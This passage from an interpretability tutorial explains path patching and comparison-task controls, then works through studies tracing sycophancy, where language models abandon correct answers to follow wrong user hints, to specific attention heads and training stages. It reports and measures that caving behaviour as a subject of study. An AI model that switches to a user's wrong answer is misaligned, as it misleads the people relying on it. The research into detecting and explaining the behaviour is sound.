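Chen, Yang and colleagues also removed the selected paths. They compared three skills: using information from the previous token, continuing repeated sequences (induction), and following patterns in examples. When they removed the paths selected for any one skill, the model reproduced its original answer in at most 8% of samples on each of the three skills. When they removed a similar number of random paths (500), it did so in 18% to 30% of samples. The selected paths matter more than random ones, but the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to one skill.

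This is partly because the skills build on one another. 74% of the edges in the induction paths also belonged to the previous-token paths, so removing the previous-token paths removes most of the induction edges too. Comparing years would have been a better test, since only 13% of its edges also belonged to the induction paths, but the main removal experiment did not include it.

### Choosing comparison tasks

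The best set of comparison tasks includes some that resemble the original behaviour and some that don't. For the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9, the choices might be:

| Type of task | Example | Likely meaning of damage as large as on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation, different content | Choosing between listed colours or places | The path helps choose between options in general |
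| One step in common | Naming a capital city, if mover heads copy the answer | The path supports the shared step |
| Unrelated | Comparing years | The path does basic processing, or the patch causes general damage |

Results for related and unrelated tasks should be averaged separately. In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19. Counting ARC Challenge as an unrelated task would lower the specificity gap for ARC Easy, even though the two sets contain the same type of question.

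The model must also perform the comparison tasks well enough for damage to be measurable. In four of Li and Subramani's five models, accuracy on Boolean logic was between 57% and 72%, where guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50%. If a patch reduces a model with 57% accuracy to guessing between the two, accuracy falls by only 7 points. GPT-2 small performed too poorly on Colored Objects, so *Circuit Component Reuse* used GPT-2 medium instead. Where possible, the tasks should have similar clean logit differences, and the corrupted prompts should reduce those differences by a similar proportion.

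The replacement values should come from the task that the experimenter is measuring. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages, they took the averages from the corrupted prompts for the task being measured. Inserting the value of head 8.6 from an IOI sentence into a question about France would remove whatever the head normally contributes there, but it would also add information about names.

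The token positions on a path can also be hard to match in other prompts. The edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 acts at the last token, which every prompt has. A longer path through the second "John" has no obvious equivalent in a prompt without a repeated word, so the experimenter may have to limit the comparison to tasks whose prompts repeat a word.

Continuing the earlier example, suppose that patching the edge lowers the IOI logit difference by 0.80. The other numbers are also illustrative:

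| Task | Clean logit difference | Drop | Drop as a share of the clean score | Share relative to IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.5 | 0.80 | 23% | 1.00 |
| Comparing years | 2.0 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.44 |
| Capital cities | 5.0 | 0.70 | 14% | 0.61 |

The claim for this edge required its share on another task to be less than half its share on IOI. The edge meets this requirement on the years task but not on the capital cities task. The average share on those two tasks is 12%, so a specificity gap calculated down the column would be 11 percentage points. Reporting only that average would hide the difference between the two results.

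Before describing the edge as specific to IOI compared with the year-comparison task, the experimenter should calculate a confidence interval over prompts for the difference between the two tasks. For capital cities, the next step is to check where head 9.9 attends before and after the patch. If its attention moves away from the country's name, the edge probably helps the model select what to copy in both tasks. If its attention barely changes, the drop must come from another effect of the altered query, which the IOI-based account of the path doesn't explain.

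## A full example: how a user's hint reaches the answer

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Gupta and colleagues traced this switch to a few attention heads, tested a path between them, and studied how training changes the effect of the hint. They used many of the tests described so far, and the path passed some and failed others.

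### The behaviour and its measures

Gupta and colleagues gave the models every question twice, once on its own (uncued) and once with a hint that favours a wrong answer (cued). The four types of cue are an answer the user suggests, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong label.

The caving rate is the number of flips divided by the number of questions the model gets right without the cue. If a model gets 200 questions right and flips on 60 of them, its caving rate is 30%. Caving rates ranged from 4% to 98% for the aligned models, which were trained further to act as assistants. Susceptibility, the rise in the cued option's probability, also measures shifts that don't change the answer.

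The code that loaded the prompts had removed the cue from 24% of the suggested-answer pairs, so their two versions were identical. A model can't flip on identical prompts, so the researchers excluded these pairs from the caving and susceptibility rates. Including them would have made the models look more resistant than they were. Any patching experiment needs a similar check that each corrupted prompt differs from its clean partner.

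### Finding the readers and writers

To find the heads involved, the researchers ran a cued prompt and replaced one head's output at a time, at the last token, with that head's output on the uncued prompt. They ranked heads by the share of flips this reversed, then labelled them by where they attend from the last token. A reader attends most often to the letter of the cued option. Resetting a writer reverses many flips, but its strongest attention is usually on other tokens.

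In Gemma-2-2b, a search of layers 13 to 18 found four readers (13.2, 13.6, 14.2 and 18.6) and three writers (15.7, 16.4 and 17.3). Resetting all seven reversed 89% of the flips used to select them and 80% of the held-out flips. Resetting each of thirty random sets of seven heads reversed 4% of the selection flips on average, and at most 29%.

The attention measure can't show that the "reader" heads actually read the cue. The cued letter also appears in the option labels, and a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option. In two other models, the researchers checked prompts with no cue. The readers attended most to the letter in question 22% to 47% of the time when the model chose that option, but only 4% of the time when it answered correctly. The attention pattern is therefore only descriptive, and the causal evidence comes from resetting the heads.

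The same heads respond to different cues. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the best eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of held-out flips across all four cue types, while resetting random sets reversed at most 8%. When one cue type was left out of the selection of heads, the selected heads still reversed 81% to 98% of that type's flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the best eight heads reversed only 44% of flips, so the effect there is spread over more heads.

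### Testing the path from readers to writers

The proposed path runs from the readers to the writers and then to the answer. Reader 18.6 comes after all three writers and can't feed them, so the test in Gemma-2-2b used the other three readers. The researchers reset those readers on cued prompts, first letting the writers change in response and then freezing them at their values from the cued prompt.

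| Heads reset | Flips reversed, out of 76 | Reversed with the writers frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three early readers | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Three random heads from layers 13 to 18 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Sixteen of the readers' 17 reversals depend on the writers, but so do 7 of the random heads' 10 reversals. Several routes seem to pass through the writers, which is why the path isn't specific to these readers.

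Counting flips may exaggerate how much of the effect runs through the writers. Suppose the cued option leads the correct one by 1 logit, and resetting the readers reduces that lead by 1.2, with 0.6 coming through the writers and 0.6 by other routes. The answer then changes back to the correct option. With the writers frozen, the lead falls by only 0.6, so the model still chooses the cued option. Counting flips would credit the writers with the whole reversal, although they carried half of the effect. Reporting the logit difference for both conditions would avoid this.

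#### What more random sets would add

With a single random set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. This set may also have been unusually strong, perhaps because it happened to include an influential head. Its three heads reversed 13% of flips, while the random sets of seven heads averaged 4% on the selection flips.

A better control would match the readers' layers, with two heads from layer 13 and one from layer 14. Gemma-2-2b has eight heads per layer, which leaves six other heads in layer 13 and seven in layer 14. There are 15 ways to choose two heads from six, so there are 15 × 7 = 105 possible control sets. The experimenter could test them all and count how many lose at least 16 reversals when the writers are frozen:

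- If four sets do, p = 5/106 = 0.047, which is some evidence that these readers send more through the writers than other heads at the same depth.
- If 20 sets do, p = 21/106 = 0.20, and the readers don't stand out.

Another useful control would be to freeze three other heads from layers 15 to 17 instead of the writers. If that also blocked most of the readers' effect, the writers would not be special as receivers.

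#### Why the path may not exist in larger models

There is evidence for a small set of influential heads in several models, but the path test, which supports a route from readers to writers, covers only Gemma-2-2b. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, resetting any one of the listed readers reversed almost no flips, and the same was true of two of the three readers in Llama-3.1-8B. Two of Llama's readers, heads 18.28 and 20.14, also can't send anything to its main writer, head 17.24, because they are in later layers.

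### What training changes

A common explanation for this behaviour is that alignment training teaches models to agree with users. If that training had built the behaviour into these heads' own weights, restoring their weights from before alignment should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned as an assistant. Its caving rate stayed about the same, going from 0.80 to between 0.81 and 0.82. Copying whole early layers from Tulu into the base model raised the base model's rate from 0.21 to 0.90, so copied weights can change the behaviour in this setup. But the copied heads still received their inputs from the aligned model, and training could have changed those inputs.

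Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues was enough to make the base model follow cues in a chat format, where it switched its answers to match them at a rate of 0.86 to 0.94. Resetting the eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of those switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The training seems to have activated existing heads rather than creating new ones.

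### Swapping attention patterns between two training stages

The last training stage, reinforcement learning (RL), made the models more susceptible to hints. Before RL, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B both go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. RL raised susceptibility by about 0.075 in both models when the hints were suggested answers worded with different degrees of confidence. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, which included larger versions of the models and other cues.

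To find out whether attention explains the rise, Gupta and colleagues ran the DPO and RL versions on the same prompts and recorded their attention weights. They then reran each version with the other's weights in six layers: 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo, just below the first reader. Everything else stayed the same. They scored the swap by

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

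where $S$ is susceptibility. If the DPO version scores 0.30, the RL version scores 0.40, and the DPO version reaches 0.37 with the RL version's attention, $M$ is 0.7.

On held-out questions, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73. Answers to uncued questions stayed correct, so the swap didn't simply damage the models. But the stages differed by about 0.075, so an $M$ of 0.7 means the cued option's probability changed by only about 5 percentage points.

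#### Why the first controls failed

Random sets of layers served as controls. The preset rule that Tulu failed required the middle layers to have more than twice the effect of the strongest set with no middle or reader layers.

Two of Tulu's random sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer, and they scored 0.63 and 0.74. To pass, the middle layers would have needed a score above 1.48, far beyond a complete transfer. These sets were poor controls because layer 17 is a later part of the proposed route. The other version's attention in that layer already reflects what its earlier layers did, so copying that attention can reproduce their effect without changing the earlier layers.

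The researchers then tested layer 17 separately and drew 20 new random six-layer sets for each model, excluding the middle, reader and writer layers. They set the new rules before running these controls. The table gives $M$ for the two directions of each swap.

| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Writer layer 17 | 0.68 and 0.64 | no separate writer layer |
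| Middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88 and 0.89 | no separate writer layer |
| Three reader layers | −0.29 and −0.27 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| 20 new random sets | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

In Tulu, the separate effects of the middle layers and layer 17 add up to about 1.4, but their combined effect is only 0.88. We would expect this overlap if the middle layers act partly by changing where layer 17's heads attend. Swapping the middle layers while freezing layer 17's attention would test this directly. The reader layers fit the original account less well, since swapping them in Tulu moved susceptibility in the wrong direction.

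The new controls show that the middle layers matter more than layers outside the circuit, but not that they matter more than every other part of the model, which the original rule was meant to test. The researchers also discovered the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used for the second test. Results for two other types of cue help address this reuse. In three of the four combinations of model and cue, the difference between the stages was large enough to measure, and the swap moved 48% to 78% of it. Of 48 control results, 45 were between −0.3 and 0.3, and the largest was 0.47.

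#### Queries, keys and values

Gupta and colleagues also swapped the queries, keys and values of the middle layers separately. In OLMo, the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference, while the keys and values each moved less than 30%. In Tulu, the queries moved 46% to 50%, the keys 35% to 45% and the values 33% to 38%. The change is therefore mainly in the queries in OLMo, but spread more evenly across queries, keys and values in Tulu. Each swap covers every head and token in six layers, so none isolates a path between particular heads.

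### Free-form answers and correct hints

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads matter much less when the model writes its own answer. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, resetting the circuit reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set. Resetting only the writers reversed 10, so also resetting the readers made the result worse.

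Resetting the circuit worked better when a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn. It restored the answer in 75% of cases in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama, while resetting random heads restored it in 3% or less. In Llama, the whole effect came from resetting the writers.

Turning down attention to the cue looks like an obvious remedy, but it also makes the model ignore good advice. The researchers multiplied all attention to the cue in Gemma-2-2b by 0.1:

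| Cue | Measure | Normal attention | Attention × 0.1 | Without the cue's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Chooses the suggested option | 84% | 31% | 14% |
| Correct suggestion | Answers correctly | 98% | 67% | 57% |

The change removed about three quarters of the harm from wrong suggestions and about three quarters of the benefit from correct ones. In a smaller test on Llama, it removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit. The intervention therefore acts on following suggestions in general, whether they are correct or wrong.

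*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. The vector was meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but it represented agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, it reduced agreement with correct statements of difficult facts by 30%.

### Which heads and routes other studies found

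#### Heads that carry the user's opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated heads that carry an opinion from heads that select an answer. Suppose the right answer is D, and the user's opinion makes the model choose B. In a control prompt without an opinion, the researchers swapped the labels of those two options, so B became the right answer. The model's answer changes from D to B in both cases, but only the first change involves an opinion.

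They then copied the last token's state from the original prompt into each altered one, layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying began to undo the opinion's effect at about layer 12, but undid the label change's effect only from layer 17. Heads before layer 17 that matter only when there is an opinion are therefore good candidates for carrying the opinion. Resetting the four strongest reduced the rate of wrong agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

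These early heads seem to carry a reference to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied a head's output into an unrelated question, the early heads raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the later heads.

#### Heads that copy the selected option

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* studied longer arguments for wrong answers. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the output of attention head 17.24 with its output from a run without the argument raised the right answer's probability by 47 percentage points. The same change to the next most influential head raised it by 12 points. Restoring only head 17.24's attention pattern raised it by 42 points. This head mostly attends to the end of an option and copies that option's identity, so the argument works mainly by changing which option the head attends to.

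| | Gupta and colleagues' circuit | Opinion study | Persuasion study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version | 3.1, 8B | 3.1, 8B | 3, 8B |
| Late stage | Head 17.24 (main writer) | Heads from layer 17 onwards | Head 17.24 (decision head) |
| Earlier stage | Attention in layers 10 to 15, tested in Tulu | Opinion signal from about layer 12 | Heads that read the argument, before layer 17 |
| Test of the link between stages | Freezing, in Gemma-2-2b only | None; inferred from the layers and the label control | Freezing and replaying attention patterns |

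The studies' results for the late stage agree closely. Head 17.24 is the main head in two related Llama models, and head 18.19 is the strongest in both studies of the same OLMo-2-7B checkpoint. Heads 15.8 and 15.11, which Gupta and colleagues call writers, are also among the persuasion study's auxiliary heads.

The studies also agree that much of this mechanism exists before alignment. Chen and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The top early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning (0.116 compared with 0.051), while the effect of the late heads hardly changed. This fits the finding that training changes how strongly a model uses an existing mechanism.

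#### Where the accounts differ

The two results for free-form answers can both be true because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues compared rankings of early heads and found that eight of their ten strongest were also among the top ten on open trivia questions. Gupta and colleagues measured how many answers a fixed set of heads can restore, and their circuit restored few free-form ones. That circuit includes late, letter-related heads, so it could restore few free-form answers even if the same early heads rank highest in both formats.

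A generic challenge such as "Are you sure?" seems to work through a partly different mechanism. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several heads specific to the challenge encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it.

The studies also describe different routes to the late heads. In the opinion study, early heads write to the last token, where they could change a later head's query. In the persuasion study, earlier heads write to the option tokens, which changes the later heads' keys. The order of the prompt may explain the difference. The persuasive argument comes before the options, so information from it can reach the option tokens. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models, the opinion comes after the options, so it can't affect their tokens.

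The late stage is not specific to bad advice either. The persuasion study also used questions that the model could answer only after receiving more evidence. Head 17.24 again had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and its output alone produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases. The head seems to select whichever option the context favours, which would explain why reducing attention to hints in general also removes the help of correct ones.

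The next test in Llama could path-patch heads 15.8 and 15.11 into head 17.24, first into its query at the last token and then, separately, into its keys at the end of each option. Running both tests with the hint placed before the options, and again with it placed after them, would show whether the route depends on the order of the prompt. The other heads in layer 15 could serve as sender controls, and repeating the tests with a correct hint would show whether the same edge also carries useful advice.
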